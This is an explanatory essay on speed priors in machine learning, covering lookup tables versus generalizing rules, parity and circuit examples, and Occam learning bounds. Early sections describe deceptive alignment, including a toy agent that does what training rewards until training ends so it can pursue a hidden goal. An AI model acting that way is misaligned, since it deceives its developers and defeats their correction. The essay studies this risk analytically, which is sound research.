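# Speed pressure, memorization and generalization in learned programs

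## The question and the ideas it needs

A speed prior is a preference for faster programs among those that explain the same data equally well. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2000 as part of a theory of prediction. Almost two decades later, researchers began applying it to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of them hoped that pressure towards speed would rule out a dangerous kind of system. A persistent objection is that the fastest way to get a fixed set of answers right may be to store them, and a program that has only stored answers cannot answer questions outside the set.

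Two programs can each correctly label the same 500 six-digit numbers as "prime" or "not prime" in different ways. One divides its input by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the input's square root, and answers "not prime" as soon as a division leaves no remainder. The other looks up the input in a sorted list of the 500 numbers and returns its label, or a blank if the number is not in the list. Both programs give the same answers on the 500 numbers, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than the data.

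A program here is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, which includes a trained neural network as well as these two. The sorted list is a lookup table, a program that stores answers to particular inputs and retrieves them. It is an example of memorization, which means fitting the training data by storing its answers, without a rule that works on other inputs. The table contains 500 labels and no method for testing whether a number is prime. Generalization means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data, as the division program does for the other 899,500 six-digit numbers.

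The two programs differ in description length and running time. Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a program down in a fixed language. Each six-digit number takes 20 bits and its label one more, so the table's 500 entries alone take 10,500 bits. The division program is a few lines of code, say 500 bits, and its length doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Running time is the number of steps a program takes on an input. Searching the table, which is sorted, takes at most nine comparisons. The division program stops after one division if the input is even but needs 998 for a prime just under a million, so one has to choose between average and worst-case running time, though the table is faster by either measure here.

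A prior is a weighting over programs, fixed before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, a program's weight after the data is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. Both programs reproduce all 500 labels, so each gave the data probability 1, and the prior alone determines the ratio between their weights. A simplicity prior gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. The usual version gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so the division program gets about 2^10,000 times the weight of the table. A pure speed prior, which depends only on running time, gives the table more weight.

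Hardly anyone in machine learning writes the prior down. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), a post on an alignment forum, describes training as a search for a program that looks good on the training data. In practice, the candidate programs are the possible parameter settings of a neural network. The prior is then whatever makes training more likely to find one good-looking program than another. According to the post, there is evidence that standard training already favors simple functions. A penalty on running time is therefore added to an existing simplicity bias, and nobody can apply a pure speed prior to a real network.

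### Why anyone would want fast programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict the next symbol of a sequence, assuming only that the symbols come from some computable probability distribution. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the construction in terms of a universal machine, one that can run any program. If the machine is fed fair coin flips, the prior probability of a string x is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. This is a sum over all the programs that produce such output. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs dominate the sum and the prior favors simple explanations. The sum can't be computed, because no algorithm can determine, for all the programs that are still running, which will eventually print x.

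Schmidhuber wanted a replacement for Solomonoff's prior that a computer could evaluate. He also objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, as he explains in Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, a lecture for a general audience. A short program can run for longer than the age of the universe without penalty, which is a poor match for what most people mean by "simple". He points out that most of the data on an ordinary computer took a few microseconds to compute, some took seconds, and very little took days. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) takes a similar approach, postulating that all the strings an optimal search through programs cannot produce within time t should together receive a probability of 1/t. He then devoted a paper to the idea, *The Speed Prior* (2002). His prior is computable, but Filan and colleagues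 later proved that computing it takes more than polynomial time.

Schmidhuber applied his prior to physics, not to safety. He assumed that a program drawn from it generates the history of the universe. From this he concluded that the universe has a chance of at most 2^(−n) of reaching 2^n times its present age, and that events that look random, such as beta decay, really come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists have yet to find.

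The alignment motive needs more explanation, and its vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A learned optimizer ("mesa-optimizer" in the paper) is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal procedure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything.

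The learned goal of such a model is the objective that guides its search. Training evaluates the model's behavior, not the goal behind it, so the learned goal can differ from the one the developers trained for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. The two goals lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. As with the two prime-number programs, the training data fits both goals equally well, so something else has to determine which one the model learns.

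Deceptive alignment is a worse case, in which the model behaves as the training goal asks but does so to serve a different goal. The paper's toy example is a small grid with a corner A and a corner B. Training rewards the agent for reaching A, but the agent's own goal is to reach B as often as possible over five rounds. If it makes a wrong move in either of the first two rounds, training changes its goal to A. After those two rounds, its goal can no longer change. An agent that heads straight for B gets there only once before its goal is changed, while one that goes to A twice first can then reach B three times. So a B-seeking agent that understands its situation well does what training rewards until training ends. The example requires the agent to have a goal that extends past the next update, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end.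 Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a risk of more advanced systems, and were certain that the machine learning of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimizers.

That situational reasoning takes computation, which adds to running time. A year earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had guessed that the fastest way to solve any particular problem would not contain a hidden agent of this sort, which he called a daemon. His argument, in *Open question* (2018), is about circuits, meaning networks of logic gates. If a circuit derives the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out the derivation and have the conclusion built in. Hubinger and colleagues also hypothesized that, for learned optimizers in general, a penalty on running time should favor models that use rules of thumb prepared during training over models that search for good actions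 while they run. They expected a penalty on description length to do the opposite, since a search procedure is a very compact way to write down a complicated policy.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses the hope that strong selection for speed might favour honest models over deceptive ones. A deceptive model has to spend time checking whether training is over, while a model with the intended goal does not. Hubinger argues that this hope is unreliable because it may fail when the fast program is itself a learning procedure.

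It is unclear how many people ever fully held the hope. Carauleanu, in a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, said many saw the speed prior as a very good candidate for avoiding deceptive models. A reader asked who had said they believed that. Christiano thought the question about circuits had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior. He valued it mainly as practice for harder questions. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* notes that AI laboratories may need little persuading to adopt a speed penalty, since programs that use less computation cost less to run.

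### One name for a formula and a family

The phrase "speed prior" has two meanings because it has two histories. In Schmidhuber's work it names one formula. In 2016, Filan and colleagues widened it slightly to cover any prior with two properties. First, the total probability of everything that no program can compute within time t must be at most inversely proportional to t. Second, as a sequence gets longer, programs much slower than a known fast one must contribute a share of the probability that approaches zero. They knew of only two priors with both properties, Schmidhuber's and their own.

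Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) uses "the speed prior" far more loosely, for a whole class of priors. The class includes combinations of circuit size (the number of gates) and circuit depth (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output), as well as combinations of description length and average or worst-case running time. A commenter found it "pretty nonstandard" to count circuit size as speed rather than simplicity. The complaint has some merit, because a circuit with more gates also takes longer to write down, as Hubinger acknowledges in the post. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, which appeared eight weeks later, uses "speed prior" only for the number of steps on an average input and lists circuit size and circuit depth as separate priors.

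Elsewhere in 2022, another reader objected that the name already belonged to Schmidhuber's construction and that using it for a general idea had been confusing. The reader suggested writing "a speed prior" for the general idea, which is a good solution. A speed prior is then any prior that penalizes running time, and Schmidhuber's formula is one example. The distinction matters because a lookup table can count as very fast under one speed prior and be heavily penalized under another.

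### Three tests and one worry

Hubinger uses three criteria to judge a prior from the standpoint of safety. First, it should favour good models over bad ones. For instance, it should favour a model that answers questions by reporting what it has worked out over one that works out what a human would say. Second, it should be competitive to implement, so that developers who use it get systems that perform about as well and cost about the same as those they would have got without it. Third, it should favour models that generalize well, since a safe model that fails on new inputs will not be competitive either.

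A prior can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* warns that simple functions tend to generalize, while simple programs may be more likely to deceive. An ideal simplicity prior like Solomonoff's fails on implementation because no computer can evaluate it. Hubinger uses this to defend speed priors, arguing that they should be compared with other priors that people could actually use.

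The worry about lookup tables is that they fail on inputs that weren't in the training data. If a training process penalizes running time heavily enough, Hubinger says, "you just get a lookup table that memorizes everything", because retrieving stored answers is faster than computing them.

Three conditions must hold for that to happen. First, retrieval has to be faster than computation on whatever measure of speed the prior uses. It is for primes, where the rule is slow, but it would not be for telling odd numbers from even ones, where the rule only reads the last binary digit. Second, the penalty on steps has to outweigh the table's extra length, which was 10,000 bits in the example. The outcome therefore depends on the exchange rate, the number of bits of description length that a prior will accept to save one step. Third, the training data have to leave something out, since a table of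 all 900,000 six-digit numbers makes no mistakes on six-digit numbers. Hubinger relies on the last two conditions when he argues the other side. He thinks it is unclear how bad the problem is, given diverse enough data and a reasonable mixture of speed and simplicity.

The training process must also be able to find the table. The argument is about a process that compares every possible program and picks the fastest. Real training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and an ordinary network of fixed size does about the same amount of computation on every input, whether its parameters encode a rule or a table of answers.

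## Why the fastest program that fits the data is often a lookup table

Before Hubinger, Charlie Steiner had said that strong enough pressure for speed produces a lookup table. Commenting in 2018 on cousin_it's *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), a post about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, Steiner wrote that judging models only by speed "lands you with a lookup table that stores the results you want". Another commenter in 2022 was fairly confident that a pure speed prior does not generalize at all, since it yields a binary search tree that contains only the training data.

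All three state the conclusion with little argument. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The penalty falls on running time alone, so a program can be any length.
2. A stored answer adds no running time on inputs for which the program does not retrieve it.
3. Retrieving an answer takes fewer steps than computing it.
4. The stored answers contain no information about other inputs.

The premises about time and length imply that the fastest program is a lookup table, which, by the premise about other inputs, fails on any new input.

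Steiner's own example was a table of verdicts on N statements of arithmetic, each of which has either a proof or a disproof. The table's length is proportional to N. A program that searches through all possible proofs is far shorter, about log N by Steiner's estimate, but its running time grows faster than any computable function of N. Steiner then supposed that programs are penalized by some function of their length plus some function of their running time. Unless the length penalty rises extremely fast or the time penalty extremely slowly, the table has a lower total penalty than the search for large enough N. So for some tasks, a lookup table is still favored when length is penalized as well as time.

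cousin_it replied that Schmidhuber's speed prior adds the length to the logarithm of the time. That is still not enough to rescue the search, because if a function outgrows every computable function, so does its logarithm. Steiner thought the logarithm might nevertheless favor plenty of mathematical programs that are neither tables nor brute-force searches. Ordinary software for arithmetic is like this. It adds two numbers by a method, without storing the sum or looking for a proof of it.

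### A tree that reads ten bits

On a smaller task, we can work out what the fastest program looks like. The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. Suppose the inputs are all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and the training data is a random 1,000 of them, labeled with their parity. We measure running time as the average number of input bits a program reads per training example. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, so a program that is right on every string has to read all 20 bits.

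A program that only has to be right on 1,000 training strings can read about ten bits of each input. It can be a decision tree, which reads one bit, uses its value to choose which bit to read next, and continues until it reaches a leaf with a stored answer. Each bit rules out about half of the remaining examples, so after ten bits about one of the 1,000 is left. The tree can stop sooner if all the remaining examples have the same answer.

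A formula in *Renewal theory in analysis of tries and strings* (2009) gives a more precise estimate. A tree that reads the bits in order needs an average of about log₂ n + 1.33 bits to separate one of n random strings from all the others, or 11.3 bits for 1,000 strings. The parity task takes only 10.3 bits on average, because the tree only has to separate each string from the 500 or so with the opposite answer. A tree that chooses its bits well needs slightly fewer.

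On new strings, the tree does no better than chance. When it reaches a leaf after reading 10 bits, the other 10 bits have 1,024 possible combinations. Exactly 512 of these make the parity odd, so the leaf's answer is right for half of the strings that reach it. The same is true of any leaf that leaves at least one bit unread. If every leaf does, the tree is right on 524,288 strings. These include the 1,000 training examples, so it is right on 523,288 of the 1,047,576 other strings, or 49.95%.

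Unlike the table of six-digit numbers, the parity tree never returns a blank. A program has to read essentially all of a string to confirm that it is one of the 1,000 examples. This check would add about ten bits to the running time on every training example without changing any answers, so the fastest program leaves it out. As a result, the program gives a definite answer to every string, and its output doesn't show whether that answer was stored or is worthless.

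In *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), Carauleanu estimated that a table's lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. In the comments, a reader objected that a hash table, which calculates an entry's storage location from the input, takes the same time however many entries it has. Christiano agreed that a table is always faster than a learning procedure if the program can use just the part of the table it needs, but he pointed out that reading an n-bit input and writing an m-bit output takes at least n + m operations.

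On the parity task, a hash table that reads the whole string is no faster than the rule, since both read 20 bits. Christiano suggested that the most extreme speed penalties amount to something like query complexity, the number of input bits a program has to read. The tree does best on this measure. However, the measure ignores memory size, although a larger memory takes longer to access in a physical machine.

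### Work that training never required

Models can learn to rely on part of the input because that part was enough in training, which is a familiar problem in machine learning. For example, a classifier might recognize camels by the sand behind them, which researchers call a shortcut feature. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), models that rely on such features do well on the training set and on a test set from the same source, but poorly on other kinds of data.

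The parity tree does worse than that. It fails even on new strings from the same source, because 19 bits of a random string carry no information about its parity. Suppose instead that the training strings all came from a biased source in which the first bit always matched the parity. The fastest program would then read only the first bit. It would score 100% on new strings from that source but 50% on unbiased ones, which is how a shortcut feature behaves.

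Shortcut learning also happens in networks trained without a penalty on running time, so it is only indirect evidence about speed priors. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separately varied how well a feature predicts the answer and how available it is to the model. The bias towards shortcuts was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it increased with depth.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer, and found that the effect of the skew was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers by forgetting the defining one. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation, so the shortcut saves it no time. Networks evidently learn to rely on partial cues that fit the data even when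 training doesn't reward speed. The comparison doesn't show how much worse a time penalty would make this.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes two more ways for a program to save time by leaving out work. One is loop inlining. A loop repeats instructions until some condition holds, and must test the condition on every pass. If the training data never require more than a certain number of passes, a program can contain that many copies of the instructions and skip the tests.

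A program that computes the parity of a string of any length could read a bit, update a running total, check whether the string has ended, and repeat. If the training data contain every 20-bit string and no others, a program made of 20 copies of the first two steps does the same job without the checks. It is right on all 1,048,576 of those strings, but on a 21-bit string it ignores the last bit and gives the wrong answer whenever that bit is 1. Unlike the tree, this program applies a rule, but only up to a fixed length.

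In Hubinger's other example, the task is to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing around in a cube under Newtonian physics. In the training data, most spheres collide only with their close neighbors. A simplicity prior should favor a general procedure that handles a collision between any two spheres, since restricting it to neighbors would make its description longer, but a speed prior favors checking only for local collisions.

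With 1,000 spheres, a program that checks every pair for collisions makes 499,500 checks at each moment. If each sphere has ten neighbors, a local program that checks only a stored list of neighboring pairs makes 5,000, about a hundredth as many. The list takes about 100,000 bits, at 10 bits to identify each sphere in a pair, but a pure speed prior does not penalize program length. Once the spheres start to mix, however, the local program can let two spheres pass straight through each other if they were not neighbors during training, because it never checks that pair.

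Real physics simulations avoid most of the checks without making this mistake. They sort objects by current position and compare only those that are close together. This is fast and still works after the spheres have mixed, but keeping the positions sorted takes some time. If the neighbors never changed during training, a fixed list would be even faster. Hubinger's example therefore depends on training data in which an object's neighbors stay almost the same, and it doesn't show that every fast method of finding collisions is brittle.

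### When the rule is faster than the table

Computing an answer is sometimes faster than looking it up. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* gave the example of a function that returns the last bit of its input. Computing that bit takes the same short time however long the input is, while a lookup takes longer as the table grows.

Suppose the answer for each of the 1,000 training strings is its last bit instead of its parity. A program that returns the last bit fits the data after reading one bit, and it is right on all 1,048,576 strings. No program can fit the data without reading any bits, because the answers vary. Another program that reads one bit would have to use one of the other 19, and the chance that any of these matches all 1,000 answers is about 19 in 2^1,000. A pure speed prior therefore selects the correct rule here.

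Many rules fall between these two cases. A rule that always needs k of the input bits is faster than the tree roughly when k is smaller than the base-2 logarithm of the number of training examples. The threshold is about 10 bits for a thousand examples and about 30 for a billion.

Hubinger replied to the commenter that he was assuming the intended function takes longer than a lookup, which he considered very mild for any realistic task. This assumption is plausible for a whole task such as labeling photographs, because the correct label presumably depends on thousands of bits. It is less plausible for the small decisions inside a large program. Many of these depend on only a few bits, and for those a speed penalty can favor the rule over a lookup table.

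### How much data it takes

Hubinger used the spheres to illustrate his reply about diverse training data. He argued that a prior on circuit size should already handle collisions at new positions within a local region, and that data with enough mixing would allow it to learn the whole problem. This reply relies on a prior that also penalizes description length, as a prior on circuit size does. Under a pure speed prior, adding data helps much less.

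Doubling the number of parity examples makes the tree read about one more bit per example. With half of all the 20-bit strings in the training data, a tree that reads the bits in order still averages about 19.2 bits, against 20 for the rule. Even when the training data includes all but one of the 1,048,576 strings, a tree can still be faster than the rule. The missing string differs by one bit from each of 20 others, and the tree can skip the bit that separates it from one of these neighbors. It then reads 19 bits on that neighbor and 20 on every other training example. The tree therefore gives the missing string its neighbor's answer, which is wrong because the two have opposite parities.

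The error disappears only when the data cover every 20-bit string, which leaves no new strings to test. Parity is an extreme case because changing any bit changes the answer. The last-bit rule is selected with a handful of examples. The outcome depends on whether the data contain enough of the combinations that determine the answer, and a large dataset may still lack them.

A program can also store only some of the answers. Commenting on Carauleanu's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern gave the example of chess endgame databases. An ordinary file compressor can barely shrink a few petabytes of them, but a program of some kilobytes can compute them. A program selected for both length and speed would probably store the most frequent endgames, in a few megabytes, and calculate the rest when needed, using the stored positions to speed up the calculation. Such a program still generalizes because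 it contains the method for calculating endgames it hasn't stored. The stored part makes it faster on common positions, and the penalty on length keeps that part from growing to cover everything.

### What happens on a new input

A lookup table's entries do not determine what the program does with an input that isn't in the table. The program could return a blank, always give the same answer, or copy the answer of the most similar stored example. These defaults can differ greatly in accuracy.

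Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, showed that similarity to training examples is a poor guide to parity. They studied programs that compute f(x) = b + Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) and use its sign as the answer. Here x is the new input, the xᵢ are training examples, and training sets the numbers b and αᵢ. K is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function that shrinks as the distance between x and xᵢ grows, so nearby examples have the most influence. They proved that with Gaussians of one fixed width, centered on input strings, such a program needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to compute the parity of every d-bit string. For 20 bits, that is 524,288, or half of all the strings.

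The proof starts with programs that have no constant b. To solve parity, these must give every string a nonzero coefficient α, positive for one parity and negative for the other. Adding b is equivalent to adding the same amount to every coefficient. If fewer than half of the strings had nonzero coefficients, at least one odd string and one even string would both have a coefficient of zero. They would still be equal after adding b, so the program could not solve parity.

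Predicting parity from similar strings fails because a string's closest matches, which differ from it by one bit, all have the opposite parity. Bengio and colleagues note that a trained program of this type can even learn something like the reverse of parity on new strings. Yet parity is easy to describe, and they point out that a prior favoring short C programs would make it easy to learn for strings of any length.

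A small set of examples can be enough with a better default. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) includes a test of TabPFN-v2, a neural network that predicts labels in data tables. Its developers trained it in advance on many artificial tables, and it labels new rows by comparing them with labeled rows that the user supplies. Given 127 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings (about 12%) as examples, it predicted parity with more than 99% accuracy. With 127 examples each time, its results improved as the strings grew from seven bits to nine, then began to worsen at ten.

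A Gaussian program of the kind in the proof would need at least 512 examples to get all the ten-bit strings right. TabPFN-v2 also receives its examples as stored data, so keeping examples does not by itself prevent generalization. Its advantage comes from the procedure that turns them into an answer for a new row. That procedure is a pass through a large network, which takes far more steps than following a tree through a few bits, so a pure speed prior would reject it.

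The fastest parity tree leaves no inputs for a separate default to handle. It reads a bit only if that separates some of the training examples, since any other reading would waste time, so every leaf contains at least one training example. A new string therefore gets the answer of the training strings that match it on the few bits the tree has read. The pressure for speed has made this the default, and it predicts the parity of new strings poorly.

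### Why running time alone is not a prior

The argument so far requires only a ranking of programs from fastest to slowest. A prior must also assign them weights that add up to 1. For programs on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, no set of weights based on running time alone adds up to 1.

If a program's weight depends only on its running time, the weights of all programs cannot add up to 1. Adding instructions that never run makes a program longer but no slower, and there is no limit to how many can be added, so infinitely many programs have the same running time. They must all have the same weight. If that weight is above zero for any running time, the total is infinite, and if it is zero for every running time, the total is zero.

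Description length does not have this problem. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits, so weights that shrink quickly enough with program length add up to a finite total. Hubinger notes that circuit size also works without a separate simplicity term, since only finitely many circuits have a given number of inputs and gates.

The unused instructions matter because they may include the ones for new inputs. For example, a program might check whether its input is in a table and, if not, follow other instructions that never run during training. Those instructions could return a blank, give a random answer or compute the parity correctly. The average running time on the training data would be the same in each case, so it gives no reason to choose between them. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also points out that, even with a fixed model of computation, "the fastest algorithm"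 refers to a class of algorithms, not a single one.

One repair is to treat the pure speed prior as a limit. A program of L bits that takes t steps on average gets the weight 2^(−L) × 2^(−ct), where c is the exchange rate in bits per step. For any fixed c, the weights have a finite sum, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. As c goes to infinity, almost all the weight among programs that fit the data goes to the fastest ones, and description length only breaks ties between them. Preferring shorter programs could improve the answers on new inputs if the fastest program had a branch that no training example used, but the parity tree has no such branch.

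## How the answer depends on what counts as speed

Counting the input bits a program reads is only one way to measure speed. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger applies his warning about lookup tables to strong penalties on circuit depth and Turing machine time, but not to penalties on circuit size. A commenter on the post proposed measuring the time a physical machine would take, including signal travel time. On the parity task, with 1,000 training strings of 20 bits, whether the rule or a table is faster depends on which of these measures is used.

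| Measure | Parity rule | Table of 1,000 examples | Effect of doubling the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine steps, average | 20 | 10.3 | one more step |
| Turing machine steps, worst case | 20 | usually 18 to 20 | about two more, up to 20 |
| Circuit depth | 5 levels | 14 levels | one more level |
| Circuit size | 19 gates | about 10,000 gates | twice as many gates |
| Distance from center to edge, in gate widths | 1.7 | 13.4 | 26% farther |

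### Steps on a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells. In one step it reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right. The decision tree for parity can be stored entirely in the states, with one state for each branching point. This takes about 1,000 states, but each step counts as one however many states the machine has, so using the tree takes only the steps needed to read the bits.

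The result depends on where the machine keeps the table. If the 1,000 entries are on the tape, at 21 bits each, they fill 21,000 cells, and the machine has to cross about half of them to reach a typical entry. The rule needs 20 steps, so it would be about 500 times faster. The same commenter noted that the number of states also matters if one counts the circuitry that picks the next state. Choosing among 1,000 states takes about ten levels of gates, so the tree's 10.3 steps would take about 100 levels, while the rule could update its running total with one gate per bit.

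The tree's advantage is much smaller in worst-case time than in average time. In about 38% of random training sets, two of the 1,000 strings differ only in their last bit. A tree that reads the bits in order then needs all 20 bits to tell them apart, so its worst case is no better than the rule's. In the other training sets, the tree's worst case is usually only a step or two shorter.

### Circuit depth

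A logic gate here takes two bits and outputs one. There are 16 kinds, one for each way of assigning outputs to the four possible input pairs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so 19 XOR gates can compute the parity of 20 bits. Arranged like a knockout tournament, they form five levels.

A simple table circuit stores the roughly 500 training strings with odd parity. For each string, 19 gates in five levels check whether all 20 input bits match it. Another 499 gates in nine levels output "odd" if any string matched. The circuit has 14 levels and 9,999 gates in total. Every gate operates on every input, so average and worst-case time are the same.

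Depth therefore favors the rule over this table. No circuit with four levels could compute parity, since its output can depend on at most 16 bits. But a much larger table needs only a few more levels. Each additional level allows twice as many gates, and 14 levels have room for 16,383. Even a table covering every 20-bit string needs only 24 levels, so any rule that takes more than 24 levels on 20-bit inputs is slower than a complete table. The table's advantage grows with the number of sequential steps in the rule.

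### Circuit size

When speed is measured by circuit size, every stored answer takes up gates. According to Hubinger, the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so a prior on circuit size includes an implicit simplicity prior. Describing each gate in the parity circuit takes 4 bits for its kind and about 5.3 bits for each of its two inputs, which can come from any of 39 sources (the 20 input bits and the 19 gates). The whole circuit takes about 277 bits to describe, compared with about 306,000 for the table circuit described the same way.

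Some tables are smaller, such as the decision tree, which needs about 3,000 gates when laid out as a circuit. But there is a limit to how small they can be. There are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 strings and at most 2^980 circuits with up to 59 gates, so fewer than one labeling in a million can have a circuit that small. A circuit with only 19 gates that gets 1,000 labels right is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

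A theorem in learning theory makes this precise. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, credits the version for a finite list of candidates to Leslie Valiant's original paper on learning from random examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also an efficient learning method.

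For circuits, the proof goes as follows. Fix a list of H candidate circuits before seeing the data, and draw m examples independently from some distribution. Call a circuit bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. A particular bad circuit gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad circuits, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than H × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

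m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, any circuit on the list that fits that many examples has an error of at most ε.

For parity, each of the 19 gates has 16 possible kinds and at most 39² pairs of sources, so H is at most (16 × 39²)^19, or about 2^277, and ln H is at most about 192. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3. The formula gives (192 + 3)/0.1, or about 1,950 examples. The guarantee applies to the smallest circuit that fits these examples, because the parity circuit fits them with 19 gates and the smallest can have no more. The decision tree selected by a penalty on bits read would still do no better than chance on new strings.

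Parity allows an even stronger conclusion, because no other rule that a circuit this small can compute closely matches it. Combining 20 bits takes at least 19 gates, so a 19-gate circuit that uses every bit can use each bit and each intermediate result only once. A circuit that ignores a bit is right on exactly half of all strings. One that uses every bit but replaces an XOR with another kind of gate is right on at most three quarters, since such a gate matches the XOR on at most three of its four input pairs. With ε = 0.25 and the exact (1 − ε)^m instead of its approximation, 678 examples are enough to identify the parity rule with 95% confidence. With the original 1,000, the chance that any circuit of 19 gates or fewer that computes another rule fits is below 2^(−138).

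In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi summarize the theorem roughly as "in order to learn, it suffices to compress". A table does not compress its data. According to the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, storing examples of n bits takes n + 1 bits each, so the description grows as fast as the dataset. At 21 bits per example, the formula provides no guarantee, because its error limit is above 1,400% however many examples there are.

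### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If that distribution is the biased source, in which the first bit always matches the parity, the smallest circuit is a wire from the first bit to the output, with no gates. A penalty on circuit size therefore does not prevent this kind of shortcut.

The proof uses only the number of candidates, not their simplicity, so a list of 2^277 enormous circuits would have the same guarantee if it were drawn up in advance. Herrmann (2018), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues against using the theorem to justify a preference for simple hypotheses. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified justification in which simplicity is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, not of a single hypothesis.

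For circuit size, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the function to be learned has a small circuit. By the same counting as before, almost all functions of 20 bits need more than 30,000 gates. A prior on circuit size works well for parity because parity is one of the rare exceptions, but there is no theorem that the tasks people care about are also exceptions.

Someone also has to find the circuit. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* considers the problem of deciding whether a given circuit has an equivalent one of at most a certain size. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes the version where the input is a complete list of the function's outputs, instead of a circuit,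 as one of the few natural problems of its kind that nobody had shown to be either easy or NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this version would break most of modern cryptography, which is a good reason to expect that none exists.

Training data list only some of a function's outputs. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding the smallest circuit that matches such a partial list is NP-hard, as cited in *NP-hardness of testing equivalence to sparse polynomials and to constant-support polynomials* (2024). *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) extends hardness results to learning circuits built only from AND and OR gates and to estimating their size. It relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

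Learning doesn't require the smallest circuit. If a search finds one with 38 gates, twice the minimum for parity, the same formula gives a requirement of about 4,170 examples instead of 1,950. The circuit can be much larger than the minimum and the theorem still applies, as long as the circuit grows more slowly than the dataset. Even a circuit within a reasonable factor of the minimum may be hard to find, but these hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't rule out a method that works on most practical tasks.

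### Signals that have to travel

Circuit depth doesn't count the time a signal takes to cross a wire. Vitányi (1986), in *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, objected to this omission in the theory of parallel computing. Some theorists had measured time by the depth of a tree of processors, in which 30 levels are enough to reach about a billion of them. But if each processor has a volume of 1, n of them packed as tightly as possible fill a ball of radius (3n/4π)^(1/3), which is more than 600 for a billion. No signal travels faster than light, so the time to reach the farthest processors grows at least as fast as the cube root of n.

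The same holds for the entries of a lookup table. Going from 1,000 entries to a billion multiplies the distance by 100 but adds only 20 levels to the table's depth. For parity, the rule's 19 gates fit in a ball of radius 1.7, while the simple table's 9,999 gates need a ball of radius 13.4. The rule's advantage is therefore even greater in physical time than in depth.

On real machines, retrieval time grows faster than the cube root of n. The commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* pointed out that heat must escape through the machine's surface. If each gate gives off a fixed amount of heat, the number of gates within a radius r can grow only like r², so retrieval time grows like the square root of n. *Beyond Time Complexity* (2022) plots memory access times for two recent processor designs, from AMD and Intel, for up to about 2 megabytes of data, and a square-root curve captures the general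 trend. Larger tables need memory farther away, and according to *The Future of Memory* (2025), going to the main memory on a circuit board is an order of magnitude less efficient than staying on the chip.

Computation has to obey the same physics. Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, concluded that once machines reach the physical limits, they can keep scaling up only if each part is wired to its neighbors. Machines wired this way can still multiply matrices quickly. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) shows that a three-dimensional grid of simple processors can multiply two n-by-n matrices in time proportional to n^(2/3). The n² entries of a matrix fill a ball whose radius also grows like n^(2/3), so the multiplication takes no longer than fetching one entry from the far side of that ball, apart from a constant factor that the paper describes as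 large.

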